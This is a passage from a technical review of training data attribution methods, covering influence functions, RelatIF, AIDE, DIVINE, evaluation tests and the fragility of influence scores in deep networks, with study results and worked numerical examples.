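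*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a large study of image tasks by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), which found that heatmaps helped people no more than nearest-neighbour training images did. This result only compares the two kinds of explanation, so it could mean that neither helps much.

Experts may be able to use neighbours more critically. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), 14 physicians thought aloud while assessing a model that sorts heartbeats into four types. When they used a display of important features, they often rationalised the model's mistakes by searching the heartbeat for something to justify them. With nearest neighbours, they could relate the model's uncertainty to medical differences between the cases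 and consider whether the neighbours varied because heartbeats are naturally ambiguous or because the model had failed to learn the right distinctions.

These physicians saw how the neighbours were distributed across the classes and could compare cases from different classes, while someone who sees three training images of 0s gets only evidence for "0". That may explain why people shown neighbours were more critical in one study and more lenient in the other. But the physicians also had medical training and an editor that let them alter a heartbeat and watch the output change. Their comments describe how they reasoned and do not establish how many more errors they would catch in practice.

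### Influence-ranked examples and hidden faults

Adebayo and colleagues ranked training images by influence and asked whether the ranking helps people notice that a model relies on an irrelevant feature. For example, a model that estimates bone age from hand X-rays might learn to rely on a hospital's tag because the tag appeared on the training images of one age group. This is a judging task about the whole model instead of a single output.

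To create models with known faults, Adebayo and colleagues added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then added the same signal to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the class associated with the signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for any of the signals and classes.

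They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess classifiers of dog breeds. Only some were warned about possible irrelevant signals. The explanations were influential training images, heatmaps and concept scores. Concept scores measure how much a class depends on a feature that a person has named. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

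| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A good explanation should lower the rating of a faulty model without lowering that of a normal one. Among people who were not warned, influential images lowered the median rating of both kinds of model from 4 to 3. The images made people more cautious but did not help them tell the two kinds apart. Among people who were warned, both kinds again received the same median rating. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people who were not warned did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any of the explanations. Among people who were warned, only those shown concept scores rejected them.

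One reason for the failure is that the influence formula ranks training examples for one test input at a time. In a linear model, the gradient for a feature's weight is proportional to the feature's value in that input. If the feature is absent and its value is zero, changing its weight does not affect the output.

Suppose a spam filter scores each message by adding a weight for each word and another weight if the message has a link, and it has wrongly learned to block almost anything with a link. A user asks why it blocked a prize offer that has no link. The test gradient for the link weight is zero, so the effect that training messages had on that weight adds nothing to their influence scores. The most influential examples are likely to be other prize offers, and the filter will look sound. Those examples may correctly explain this output, but they don't show how the filter treats links.

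To expose the fault, the user would have to ask about a message with a link, which requires luck or an existing suspicion about links. The user would then have to notice that the top examples all contain links, even though they may also share a topic, a tone and a length. In the X-ray case, the user needs a test image with the hospital tag and must realise that the top training images share that tag. A blurred background is even harder to spot, because people may not notice it at all.

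Adebayo and colleagues' measurements fit this account. When the test image contained the planted signal, more of the top training images also contained it if the model was faulty. For test images without the signal, the share of top training images from the same class as the test image did not differ significantly between faulty and normal models. When the signal was present, that share was higher in faulty models, so someone who took class agreement as a sign of a healthy model would have trusted the faulty one more.

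Researchers in earlier demonstrations of influence functions did not have to search for a revealing test input. Koh and Liang had removed most of the children from the hospital data themselves, so they knew to examine a misclassified child. Adebayo and colleagues note that Han and colleagues, who studied natural language inference, also knew in advance which pattern to look for. These demonstrations show that influence scores can confirm a suspicion, which is easier than finding a fault that nobody suspects.

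People may miss a problem in a model even when they have some idea of what could be wrong. Among participants who received a warning, the median rating with influential images was the same for both kinds of model. The experiment does not show whether they overlooked the signal or saw it and failed to recognise its importance.

Because influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, Adebayo and colleagues calculated them on a simpler linear model trained to imitate each network. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's, so some of the top images may explain the linear model better than the network. Medians on a five-point scale can also hide small differences. Participants did not have to predict any outputs, so the study does not show whether influential examples would improve people's predictions.

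### What practitioners ask for

Few practitioners seem to have used training data attribution. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who build or use machine-learning systems in fields such as healthcare, telecommunications and human resources. None knew about training data attribution beforehand, though most liked the idea once they heard about it.

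Users and developers of such systems wanted different things. People who used chatbots at work were interested in examples that would add to an answer or teach them to ask better questions. A doctor wanted to see similar cases to decide how far to trust a prediction, but had little time to study any explanation. Developers wanted to improve their data, so they were interested in examples that were mislabelled, unusual or close to the boundary between two classes. One developer thought a single example from a large dataset would reveal little and preferred information about whole collections of data.

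In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) followed up these interviews with a survey of 31 model developers. The developers imagined investigating two errors, one in a bird-identification app and one in a credit-scoring system. A mock-up of a debugging tool showed them relevant training examples, and they could choose how many to see, up to ten. They could also choose whether to rank the examples by the effect of deleting them, changing their labels or giving them ten times the weight.

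Developers chose to see ten examples 64% of the time, and nobody chose fewer than three. Some might have asked for more than ten if the tool had allowed it. Developers wanted enough examples to get an overview of the error and check their ideas about its cause, though some also wanted to keep the analysis manageable. No ranking method was a clear favourite. Developers chose extra weight 39% of the time, deletion 38% and changed labels 23%.

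The developers often based their choices on what they already believed had gone wrong. For example, those who thought the training images lacked variety tended to suggest adding new data or altered copies of existing images. A ranking that can confirm a suspicion is useful to developers who work this way. But this approach also makes the problem in Adebayo and colleagues' study more likely, because a developer who investigates only familiar causes may never choose the input that would reveal an unfamiliar one.

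Developers' preferences may also differ from what helps them. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. In Ford and Keane's experiment, typical class members helped people judge labels more accurately, but people did not rate them as more helpful than ordinary neighbours. The survey of developers recorded which settings they preferred but did not test whether ten examples led to a better diagnosis than one.

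## Why the most influential examples may not be the ones to show

The five or ten training examples with the highest influence scores for an output are often mislabelled or unusual items that also rank at the top for many other inputs, and several may be near-copies of one another. Researchers have therefore proposed other ways to choose a short list of examples to explain an output, instead of simply showing the top-ranked ones, and tests for comparing these lists.

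### Why the same unusual examples keep appearing

Mislabelled and atypical examples usually have high losses and large gradients, so giving them extra weight changes the model's parameters a lot. A large change has some effect on almost any test input, even if most of the change is irrelevant to that input.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with numbers invented for illustration. Giving more weight to an outlier in the training data shifts the parameters by (−3, −4), while giving more weight to either of two typical examples shifts only one parameter, by −1. The loss on test input t₁ rises with the first parameter at a rate of 1, and the loss on t₂ rises with the second at the same rate. Negative influence is helpful because it lowers the loss.

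| Training example | Parameter shift | Influence on t₁ | Influence on t₂ | Influence on t₁ ÷ length of shift | Influence on t₂ ÷ length of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | (−3, −4) | −3 | −4 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Typical example 1 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Typical example 2 | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The outlier is the most helpful example for both test inputs. Dividing each example's score by the length of its shift (5 for the outlier, 1 for the others) ranks a different typical example first for each input.

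Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured how often this happens. For each of 10,000 handwritten digits, they found the training image that most helped a logistic regression classify it. Only 2,704 different training images came first, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 16.8%. For a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, there were also only 2,279 different top training images across 10,000 test photographs.

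Repetition within a single list has a simpler cause. Near-copies of a training example have nearly the same gradient and therefore nearly the same influence, so a second copy ranks just below the first even though the reader learns nothing new from it.

*DIVINE* uses data on law students to show what the most influential examples can leave out. It ranks training examples by how much they contributed to a difference in a model's accuracy between men and women. The top eight students had all passed their first year, and seven were men, mostly with low test scores. A more varied selection included five women with high grades who had failed. Someone who saw only the top eight would have missed this second source of the disparity.

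### Dividing influence by global effect

Barshan and colleagues wanted examples that affect one prediction strongly without changing the rest of the model much. They therefore asked which training example would change the test loss most if reweighting it could move the parameters by only a small fixed distance δ.

Extra weight ε on an example z moves the parameters by ε times the length of H⁻¹g(z), so the limit allows a weight of at most δ divided by that length. The test loss changes by this weight times the influence. Since δ is the same for every example, the ranking depends only on

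**relative influence of z on t = influence of z on t / ‖H⁻¹g(z)‖**

where the double bars mean length. Apart from a constant, this is the cosine of the angle between the parameter shift and the test gradient, so only the direction of the shift counts.

A second version limits the average squared change in the loss over outputs drawn from the model's own predictions, instead of the distance the parameters move:

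**relative influence of z on t = influence of z on t / √|influence of z on itself|**

The influence of z on itself measures how strongly extra weight on z would change the loss on z. The two versions selected similar examples in the experiments.

One experiment used a network that classifies surnames by language of origin. It correctly labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. The most helpful training examples by ordinary influence included "Tokovoi", "Nasikan" and "Bakai", all Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese. When Barshan and colleagues used relative influence instead, they got "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and "Haryukov", along with other names ending in "kov".

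The second list suggests a pattern that a reader could apply to another surname. Label leakage does not explain the difference, because every name on both lists has the training label "Russian". But a search for similar spellings might have found the second list without using the network, and there was no such comparison for surnames. On image models, relative influence and nearest-neighbour search mostly selected different images. Their selections overlapped by 26% to 35% for the digit model and by less than 6% for the photograph model.

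Barshan and colleagues also checked how much influence is lost with their method. For each of 100 test digits, they deleted the training image ranked most helpful and retrained the logistic regression. The test loss rose by an average of 0.0106 when they chose the image by ordinary influence, 0.0084 by relative influence and 0.0048 by nearest neighbour. Relative influence kept about four-fifths of the effect, while the parameters moved only a tenth as far. The standard errors were around 0.0025, so the size of the difference between ordinary and relative influence is uncertain.

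The correction can also remove an important difference between examples. In the earlier three-point example, the model has only one parameter, so every helpful example shifts it in the same direction. Relative influence therefore gives A and C the same score, although deleting C raises the test loss far more than deleting A does.

Barshan and colleagues argue that users will find the more specific examples more intuitive, but they did not test this on people. They also accept that a data scientist looking for faulty records may want to see the outliers.

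### When the outliers contain the pattern

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) show in *AIDE* that removing outliers can remove the explanation. They relabelled a collection of text messages so that most messages shorter than 30 characters with a question mark counted as spam. They left about a fifth of these messages labelled as legitimate, as exceptions to the rule. The trained classifier correctly labelled 85% of the test messages covered by the rule.

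The researchers then retrieved training examples for test messages covered by the rule. With ordinary influence, 52% of the helpful examples followed the rule and 74% of the harmful ones were exceptions to it. With RelatIF, the figures were only 22% and 10%. RelatIF also did worse with the two other planted rules. Conflicting labels had given the training messages covered by the rule high losses, so RelatIF, which plays down outliers, also played down the evidence of the rule.

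AIDE keeps an outlier if it resembles the test input. It first discards examples with unremarkable influence, and then builds a set that scores well on

**0.2 × total size of influence + 0.8 × total similarity to the test input + 0.5 × diversity**

Diversity is one minus the average similarity between the chosen examples. AIDE found 88% followers and 80% exceptions for the question-mark rule. Because similarity has a large weight, ordinary nearest neighbours might have done as well, but Nematov and colleagues did not include them in the comparison.

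AIDE also sorts the examples into four lists:

| | Same label as the prediction | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpful** | Support | Support by contrast |
| **Harmful** | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

AIDE shows different lists depending on the question. For a correct prediction, it shows the two helpful lists. For an ambiguous one, it shows "support" and "oppose" so that the user can weigh similar examples with opposite labels. For an error, it shows all four lists.

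In one case, a classifier mistook a photograph of a fish for a dog. Every picture in the "support" list showed a dog with a person, and every picture in the "oppose" list showed a fish with a person. The fish pictures in "support by contrast" had no people in them. Nematov and colleagues inferred that the classifier associated people with dogs, and found other photographs of fish with people that it had misclassified.

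The contrast made the shared feature easier to notice. This fits Peter Lipton's requirement that an explanation cite a difference between the actual outcome and its alternative. But the researchers had not planted this fault, and finding a few more errors does not prove what caused it. Editing people out of the photographs would have been a stronger test. In a separate study, 33 volunteers rated AIDE favourably, but they did not compare it with another method or predict any outputs.

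### Adding variety

DIVINE makes the trade between influence and variety explicit. It looks for a set of examples with a high value of

**total influence + γ × diversity**

and builds the set one example at a time. With γ at zero, the result is the ordinary top of the ranking. The user can raise γ until the set has lost a chosen share of its influence, or until its members are as far apart as possible. On a set of clothing images, giving up 10% of the influence bought 50% more diversity. Unlike RelatIF, this method may still select outliers, provided they differ from one another.

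The DIVINE user study is a rare simulation test with influence-ranked examples. Its 20 participants saw points on a grid, coloured by the class the model predicted, and drew a line between the two classes. Half saw five points at a time and half saw ten. The table gives the average cosine similarity between their lines and the model's, where 1 means the lines have the same direction.

| Number of points | Diverse influential points | Most influential points | Random points |
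|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The most influential points were clustered together, so it was hard to tell where the line ran elsewhere. They helped participants little more than random points did, and the results varied widely between participants. The diverse selection helped much more, but the study did not test points chosen for diversity alone. Any points spread over the grid might have worked as well, because each point's colour revealed the model's prediction there. A straight line in two dimensions is also much easier to reconstruct than a language model's behaviour.

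Variety also affected trust. Participants saw ten clothing images from each method and rated how trustworthy the resulting model seemed, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.1 with diverse images and 2.6 with the most influential ones. A developer could therefore raise people's trust by showing them different examples, without improving the model.

### Checking the class of the top example

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, proposed three minimum requirements for explanations that present similar training examples:

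- **Model randomization.** The ranking from a trained model should have little correlation with the ranking from an untrained one. If the two agree, the ranking does not depend on what the model learned.
- **Identical class.** The top example should have the label that the model predicted for the test input.
- **Identical subclass.** The experimenter randomly merges the original classes into two new ones and trains a model on the new labels. For a correct prediction, the top example should come from the same original class as the test input. If a cat and a frog both count as "animal", a picture of a cat should bring up another cat.

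Hanawa and colleagues worry that users will dismiss a sound model if its explanations look illogical. The first test checks a basic condition of faithfulness, and all the rankings in the table passed it. The other two tests concern plausibility.

| Ranking | Top example from the same class | Top example from the same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Relative influence | 77.9% | 65.9% |
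| Gradient similarity | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Gradient similarity, ignoring length | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Similarity of last-layer representations, ignoring length | 88.8% | 63.6% |

*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes that with C equally common classes, a random ranking would pass the class test with probability 1/C. Ordinary influence would therefore beat chance on a ten-class dataset, but its top example would still usually come from the wrong class. Ignoring gradient length greatly improved both gradient-based rankings, which supports Barshan and colleagues' diagnosis.

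The class test is a poor guide to whether an example helps a reader understand the model. A ranking that passes 99.6% of the time almost always leaks the predicted label. The test also rules out examples that help by contrast, such as the dogs that helped Koh and Liang's classifier recognise a fish. The subclass test is a better guide to whether an example is specific to the input, but a ranking could pass it by choosing pictures that resemble the input in ways the model ignores.

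### A score for the whole selection

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, score examples as a set rather than one by one. They fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on Tülu 3, a collection of instructions and responses. For 1,000 test instances, they then selected explanations of the models' outputs from a separate sample of about 86,600 training examples.

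Their "selection relevance" score measures how well a weighted sum of the chosen examples' gradients rebuilds the test gradient:

**score = 10 × log₁₀(average squared length of the test gradient / average squared length of the error)**

Scores are in decibels (dB). A score of 0 dB means the error is as large as the test gradient itself, which is the result of using no examples. At +10 dB the squared error is one tenth of its value at 0 dB, and at −10 dB it is ten times that value.

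Schoenegger and Roth ranked the training examples with two gradient-based methods. DataInf approximates influence functions, and LESS measures gradient similarity. They also ranked the examples by shared words, using BM25. The table gives the scores for sets of ten.

| How the ten examples were chosen | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential, or best word match | −22.87 dB | −22.28 dB | +22.24 dB |
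| Most helpful | −21.52 dB | −21.81 dB | |
| AIDE | −20.70 dB | −20.39 dB | +22.08 dB |
| DIVINE | −17.31 dB | −19.63 dB | +23.77 dB |
| Equal mix of rank and coverage | −20.26 dB | −20.21 dB | +30.00 dB |
| Random | −2.57 dB | −2.57 dB | −2.57 dB |
| Least influential, or worst word match | −0.14 dB | −0.14 dB | −1.01 dB |

"Coverage" is Schoenegger and Roth's own method for reducing repetition. It selects from the top 100 examples, favouring those that best represent the rest. For the gradient-based rankings, this improved the score by about two decibels but left it far below that of random examples. AIDE and DIVINE also left the score below that of random examples.

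On this measure, the ten least influential examples explain the model's output better than the ten most influential. Schoenegger and Roth argue that this makes sense when the goal is to support the output, because removing examples with little influence is unlikely to change it. They add that the most influential examples may be better for showing what would change the output.

To validate the score, Schoenegger and Roth trained each model for one step on a selection of examples and measured how much more likely the original output became than after a step on random examples. They call this difference "prediction support". Its correlation with the score was only 0.09 across all selections, but 0.58 among those scoring above 0 dB. They conclude that a sufficiently high score can predict whether the examples support the output.

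The results for each method are less encouraging. Above 0 dB, the correlations on the three models ranged from 0.48 to 0.53 for BM25, from −0.06 to −0.42 for DataInf, and from −0.06 to −0.38 for LESS. So for the two gradient-based methods, a higher score went with slightly to moderately less support. The pooled correlation is higher than any of the nine separate ones, so part of it must come from differences between methods or models.

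### Why uninformative examples score well

The good result for the least influential examples may be due more to how the score assigns weights than to the examples themselves. Schoenegger and Roth first find the weights that best rebuild the test gradient, then replace these with the closest set of weights that are non-negative and add up to one. The first condition stops irrelevant examples from cancelling each other out, and the second lets a reader interpret the weights as shares. But the second condition also means the score cannot simply scale down a long gradient.

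The effect is easiest to see with a selection of one, whose weight must be 1. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 0).

| Gradient of the chosen example | Relation to the test gradient | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | Same direction, similar length | 0.04 | +14.0 dB |
| (0, 0.1) | Unrelated and tiny | 1.01 | −0.04 dB |
| (−0.1, 0) | Opposite and tiny | 1.21 | −0.8 dB |
| (5, 0) | Same direction, five times as long | 16 | −12.0 dB |
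| (0, 5) | Unrelated, five times as long | 26 | −14.1 dB |

A tiny gradient scores close to 0 dB whatever the example contains, because adding it barely changes the error, and a long gradient scores badly even when it points in exactly the right direction.

More examples do not always solve the problem. Suppose the selection contains (5, 0) and a second example with a gradient of almost zero. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would rebuild the test gradient almost perfectly and satisfy both conditions. But the initial fit gives weights of about 0.2 and 0, and the closest pair to those that adds up to one is 0.6 and 0.4. The rebuilt gradient is three times as long as the test gradient, and the score is −6 dB.

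The published scores fit this account. A weighted average of gradients cannot be longer than the longest gradient in it. If every gradient were as long as the test gradient, the squared error could be at most four times the test gradient's squared length, and no selection could score below about −6 dB. For a selection to score −22 dB, its gradients must typically be at least 11 times as long as the test gradient. This is surprising because Schoenegger and Roth normalised the gradients before ranking the examples, which should have reduced the advantage of long ones. The score at the other extreme, −0.14 dB, is almost exactly what a selection would get by contributing nothing.

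An appendix to the paper compares several ways of setting the weights. Their total size was 0.23 when they only had to be non-negative and 0.14 with no conditions, so requiring them to add up to one makes them much larger than the best fit would. This requirement also causes the large negative scores. Without it, the fit could set every weight to zero, so no selection would need to score below 0 dB.

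It is less clear whether the order of the selections also depends on this requirement. Schoenegger and Roth report that other conditions did not substantially change the rankings in preliminary experiments. This is evidence that the requirement alone did not put the least influential examples ahead. However, the appendix includes only statistics about the weights, not the scores or rankings under those other conditions.

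There is also reason to expect the order to change if the weight of a single example could take any non-negative value, because its score would then depend only on the direction of its gradient. An example whose gradient is at right angles to the test gradient would score 0 dB, and one whose gradient pointed even partly the same way would score higher. Examples with high gradient similarity should therefore rank above those with almost none. Comparing the full rankings under each set of conditions would show whether the order changes.

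The high scores for BM25 are harder to dismiss because tiny gradients could not produce them. At +22 dB, the squared error is less than 1% of the test gradient's squared length, so these examples closely reproduce the gradient. Near-copies of the test instances in the training data could account for such a close match. But the score does not show that the examples helped produce the output. Schoenegger and Roth say they cannot rule out that the texts found by BM25 had little or no influence during training.

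They also did not run a user study, and they describe relevance as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. A person who reads ten training texts sees words and labels, not gradients. If the ten texts were near-copies of the test input, their gradients could reconstruct the test input's gradient almost perfectly, but the reader could still learn nothing about how the model would treat a different input.

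### Effect on the model and value to the reader

A developer investigating an error may need the examples that these methods are designed to remove. If a mislabelled message caused a spam filter to block a bank statement, that message is the most useful one to show, even if it also affected hundreds of other outputs, because a list of typical bank statements would not reveal the cause.

If the same outlier is the most influential example for both a blocked message and a delivered one, it cannot help a reader predict how the filter will treat each one. A less influential example may be more useful because it shows a pattern that the reader can apply to other messages. Typical class members had a similar advantage in Ford and Keane's study when people judged whether a label was right.

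Giving up a little influence for a clearer or more varied list seems reasonable, but the list must keep some influence if it is supposed to explain why the model produced the output. A developer could set a minimum effect, such as 80% of the effect of deleting the top ten examples, and measure each candidate set's effect by retraining without it. Among the sets that meet the minimum, the developer would choose the one that most improves simulators' predictions on separate inputs.

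The developer could then repeat the search without requiring a minimum causal effect. If the new set improves the reader's predictions much more, the requirement excluded examples that would have helped the reader. The developer could still show the new set, but should present it as illustrating how the model behaves, without claiming that those examples produced the output.

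## How far the influence scores themselves can be trusted

Relative influence, AIDE and DIVINE all start from influence scores and assume they are roughly right. If the scores are wrong, a list can look convincing even though its examples had little to do with the output. The influence formula assumes a bowl-shaped loss, converged training and an exact Hessian, and it scores one example at a time in one training run. These assumptions can all fail for deep networks.

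### Many low points and unfinished training

A neural network's loss has many minima, so retraining without one example may end at a different minimum. The influence formula describes the loss only near the current parameters, so it cannot predict a move to another minimum.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence scores with the changes in loss after retraining. They used rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Their first networks classified flowers from a few measurements and were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The correlation was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, and 0.51 when they trained without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding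 layers also lowered it.

The correlation was lower in a larger image network. For the handwritten digit with the highest test loss, the correlation across the 40 most influential training images was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters, but 0.22 in ResNet-50, which is much deeper. On CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-50 reached 0.36. The correlation also varied across test images, from 0.38 to 0.92 in the small digit network, so a developer who has checked the scores on one input cannot assume that they are accurate for another.

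Developers also usually stop training a network before it reaches a minimum. Suppose training on points A, B and C had stopped at a slope of 1 instead of continuing to 4/3 (about 1.33). The line would pass exactly through A, so the formula would give A no influence. But retraining from there without A would move the slope to 1.4. Most of that shift comes from the extra training, since the slope would have risen to 1.33 even with A still in the data.

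Basu and colleagues had this problem with ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs. Influence scores correlated below 0.15 with the results of retraining. But training a little longer on the full dataset, with nothing deleted, lowered the loss on one of the two test photographs by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066. Deleting a single photograph would probably change the loss much less. The retraining results were therefore mostly noise, which makes the low correlations weak evidence against the scores.

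### Approximate Hessians

In a deep network, the loss is flat in some directions, so the Hessian has no inverse. Practitioners therefore add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Many also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative curvature.

Changing λ can reorder the examples. The formula divides the training gradient's component in each direction by the curvature there plus λ. In a nearly flat direction with a curvature of 0.0001, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts the result to about a ninth. In a direction with a curvature of 1, it changes the result by less than 1%. An example that ranked high because of the flat direction could drop down the list, even though the model and the data stayed the same.

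For large networks, developers also have to approximate the inverse. In the flower networks, the iterative approximation gave only slightly lower correlations than the exact calculation, but the gap widened as the networks got deeper.

### Rankings that change from run to run

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained the same network several times on 1,000 handwritten 0s and 1s, changing only the random starting parameters. For each test image, they compared how two runs ranked the training images by influence. The top tenths of two random rankings would overlap by 10% on average.

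| Ranking method | Rank correlation between runs | Overlap of the top tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 26% |
| Gradient similarity | 0.66 | 59% |
| Gradient similarity, ignoring length | 0.87 | 55% |

Changing only the order of the training data gave similar results for the first two methods. The instability of leave-one-out retraining is the bigger problem, because researchers judge influence scores against it. If a second run ranks the examples differently, no set of scores can match both rankings.

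K and Søgaard then averaged the scores from 20 models and compared them with averages from another 20. For gradient similarity that ignores length, the correlation rose to 0.99. For leave-one-out retraining it reached only 0.13, and for influence functions it stayed at zero.

Twenty runs may be too few for retraining. Suppose deleting an example changes the test loss by 0.01, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. An experimenter would need about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it for the effect to be twice its standard error. This doesn't explain why averaging failed to help the influence functions. K and Søgaard inverted the Hessian exactly and found that small changes in damping altered the scores a lot, so damping may be part of the reason.

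A ranking that is stable between runs can still be wrong. In another experiment, K and Søgaard added a small visual trigger to some training images and gave them the wrong label, so that the network learned to connect the trigger with that label. The altered images should then be the most influential for a test image with the trigger. On handwritten letters, neither averaged influence functions nor ordinary gradient similarity picked out the altered images, even though the gradient similarity rankings had a correlation of 0.91 between runs.

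The instability does not affect every use of the scores. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) measured each training example's influence on itself in two language models. With one influence-function method, these scores had rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.78 between training runs, even when the starting parameters, data order and batch size changed. Self-influence can help developers find faulty data, but it does not depend on the test input, so it cannot explain a particular output.

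### What the scores estimate in a deep network

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of something other than leave-one-out retraining. They divide the mismatch into five parts:

1. **Starting point.** Retraining from scratch can end at a different low point from retraining that starts at the finished model.
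2. **Damping.** The constant λ acts as a penalty on moving the parameters.
3. **Unfinished training.** Retraining includes the effect of training for longer.
4. **Straight-line approximation.** The formula extends the effect of a tiny change in weight to a full deletion.
5. **Approximate solution.** The iterative method doesn't invert the matrix exactly.

Across several kinds of network, the first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues regard these as differences between two quantities and only the last two as errors. They call the quantity that influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response function. To find it for a training example z, one starts from the finished model and looks for the parameters that minimise

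**average change in outputs on the training data − ε × loss on z + (λ/2) × (distance the parameters move)²**

The first term uses a Bregman divergence, which uses the loss to measure how far the new outputs are from the original ones. It has almost the same effect as training the model to reproduce its own predictions. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, with ε equal to one over the number of training examples. The third keeps the parameters close to where they were. Without the second term, the finished model would already be the best solution, even if its training stopped early.

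Bae and colleagues deleted randomly chosen training images one at a time from a set of handwritten digits. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and three measures of each deletion's effect on the test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
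| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The near-zero correlations in the first column may partly reflect noise, because deleting a random image usually has a tiny effect. The last column shows that the calculation comes close to its target, but this is not independent evidence that the target is the right one for an explanation, since Bae and colleagues built the first three differences into its definition.

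Later work has adopted the new target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it to interpret influence scores for language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it as the reference for the effect of groups of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, presents it as a fix for the original formulation's poor performance in practice.

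The new target changes what a reader can conclude. Suppose a spam filter blocks a bank statement, and the explanation lists three fraudulent messages from its training data. If the scores are accurate in Bae and colleagues' sense, adjusting the trained filter to do worse on one of those messages, while changing its other outputs as little as possible, would affect its verdict on the bank statement more than doing the same with an unlisted message. The reader cannot conclude that a filter trained without the three messages would have delivered the statement. People usually take "these examples caused the output" to mean that it would have, but supporting that claim requires retraining.

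The narrower conclusion may be enough for someone who only wants to predict what the finished filter will do, because it concerns how that filter connects different messages. Bae and colleagues similarly argue that many uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not depend on exact retraining.

### Examples that act together

Adding up individual scores gives a poor estimate of what a group of examples does. Bae and colleagues found that the error from the linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more of the training data. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) describes how redundancy can distort a ranking. If 100 training examples teach the same essential fact, influence functions divide the credit among them, and each may rank below one example that teaches something unusual but less important. A list of the top five could then leave out the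 essential fact. A model may also learn something only from a combination of examples, so that no single one deserves the credit.

Guu and colleagues replace the single score with a simulation of the training run. For a chosen test input, each training step changes the loss according to

**new loss = α × old loss + β**

where α and β depend on the examples used in that step. Suppose two examples each have an α of 0.5 and a β of zero, and the loss starts at 100. The first example lowers the loss to 50 and the second lowers it to 25. The example that comes first removes 50 points and the other removes 25, whichever way round they go. A purely additive score would give each example the same effect in either position.

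To test this, Guu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model 32 times on each of two tasks, each time on a different subset of 64 from 100 examples. They fitted the simulator to 22 runs and predicted the losses in the other 10. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual final losses of the test inputs.

| Simulator | Choosing a plausible cause or effect | Deciding whether one text implies another |
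|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, summed over training | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Additive effects only | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Additive and multiplicative effects | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Part of the improvement over gradient similarity comes from using the losses recorded during training instead of estimates from gradients. The last two rows both use recorded losses, so the difference between them shows how much the multiplicative effects help. In a larger experiment with 1,024 training examples per run and a different model, the simulator's correlation fell to 0.38.

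The simulator also gives each example a fixed α and β, whatever came before it, so it treats a near-copy of an earlier example the same way as one that teaches something new. It needs many training runs and separate values for each test input, which makes it impractical for explaining a large model's everyday outputs.

### Whether different methods agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods for scoring training documents. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks, and applied every method to 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and task.

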